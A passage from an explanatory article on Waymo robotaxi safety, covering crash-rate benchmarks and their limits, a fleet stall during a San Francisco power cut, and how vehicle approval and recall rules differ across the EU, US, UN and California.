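| 26E086 | 19 Nov 2026 | 4,488 | Enters closed freeway lanes and continues | No freeway driving while Waymo develops a correction |

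Restricting the operational design domain works immediately and does not require a better neural network. Keeping cars off freeways is easy to enforce because freeways are on the map, but keeping them out of floods is harder because the car or the company has to recognise dangerous weather early enough.

### Can a car crash less and still have a serious defect?

Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026). The company's researchers explained their method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). They count crashes in which anyone reported an injury, regardless of who was at fault, and divide the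 total by the miles driven. For human drivers, they use police records and mileage estimates from the same areas, correct for crashes that police never record, and give more weight to the streets where Waymo drives most.

An invented example shows the effect of these adjustments. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles in the city centre and two in the suburbs. Waymo drives half its miles in each, so its human benchmark is four. If Waymo's own rate is 0.72, it has 82% fewer crashes than the benchmark. But if people do a tenth of their driving in the centre, their overall average is 2.4, and an unweighted comparison would give a reduction of 70%. The weighting is fair because it compares Waymo with people driving in the same places.

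The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so the result does not show that Waymo drives better than an attentive person in a new car. It is also weak evidence about deaths. At the US rate of roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, 270 million miles would bring about three deaths, so a difference of one or two could be chance.

Crash counts leave out errors that don't cause a crash, such as passing a school bus without hitting anyone or driving through an empty construction zone. Even a defect that caused crashes might hardly change the average. The faulty school-bus software was in wide use for about nine weeks, or 18 million miles. If the injury crash rate had doubled during that time, the overall reduction in injury crashes would have fallen only from 82% to about 81%.

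The average crash rate also does not show who bears the risk. A fleet that prevents many collisions between cars may still endanger children getting off a bus or people working behind traffic cones. The crash rate is good evidence that the cars reduce injuries overall, but it does not justify leaving a known defect in place when the company can correct it.

Investigators also need to look at individual crashes. According to NHTSA, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, after the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The child had minor injuries. This crash appears in the statistics as one injury crash, but they do not show whether the car should have driven more slowly past a school at drop-off time, which matters for the safety case.

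### When a whole fleet stops

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped in the streets, and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained that month that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant. According to Waymo, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that answers came late and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

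Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose 30 assistants each take 20 seconds to handle a request, so together they can answer 90 a minute. That is more than enough if 20 requests arrive a minute. If a power cut raises the rate to 120, the backlog grows by 30 a minute, and after ten minutes a car waits more than three minutes for an answer.

The robotaxis that ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco in July 2026 similarly depended on the charging supply. Having two independent computers in every car does not help when the cars all rely on the same power grid, mobile network or group of assistants and that shared service fails. A safety case therefore has to cover these services and what the fleet does when they are overloaded.

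More assistants would shorten the queue but could still give wrong answers, as in the Austin school-bus incident. Cars that need less help would be more robust. After the power cut, Waymo said it would give its cars information about outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That change needs its own tests, because a car that no longer waits for confirmation loses a check on its perception.

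### Approval before sale, or recall afterwards?

In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. For fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426 requires the authority to examine the safety concept and the manufacturer's safety management, and to have the vehicle tested. The manufacturer must also report on the vehicle's safety in service. When the regulation took effect in 2022, it allowed approvals only for small series, which for passenger cars meant up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year.

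In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. These standards cover parts such as brakes and lights, while the states have traditionally regulated driving skill by licensing human drivers. NHTSA can investigate vehicles in use and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill proposed in the House of Representatives in early 2026, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case for automated driving.

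Approval before sale can stop an unsafe design before it reaches the public, but it can also delay corrections. Waymo began installing its school-bus update six days after deciding to release it. If a new approval had taken two months, the fleet would have driven about 17 million more miles with the fault. But the August release that triggered the fault might also have needed approval, and a test with a stopped bus might have revealed the fault.

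Such a test is easy to specify now that the problem is known. An authority that tests a car for a few weeks is unlikely to find a fault that leads to one citation per 1.2 million miles. For faults this rare, good reporting from the road matters more than whether an authority approved the car first. US reporting concentrates on crashes and seems to leave out important warnings, since NHTSA relied on a media report for the first school-bus case.

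The UN regulation on automated driving systems, adopted on 24 June 2026, combines approval with monitoring in service. As of early December 2026 it is not yet in force, and it cannot take effect before late December because the 1958 agreement on vehicle regulations gives countries six months to object after the UN notifies them. Countries that apply the regulation will be able to recognise each other's approvals. The United States is not a party to the 1958 agreement and keeps its own system.

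In the EU, the requirements on a pedestrian detector come mainly from vehicle law. The AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk AI do not apply directly to safety components of vehicles that fall under the EU approval rules, but the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

California has a permit system in addition to US federal law, so the state does not have to prove a vehicle defect before restricting where a company may drive. The DMV's freeway ban took effect eight days before Waymo filed its second freeway recall and will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.
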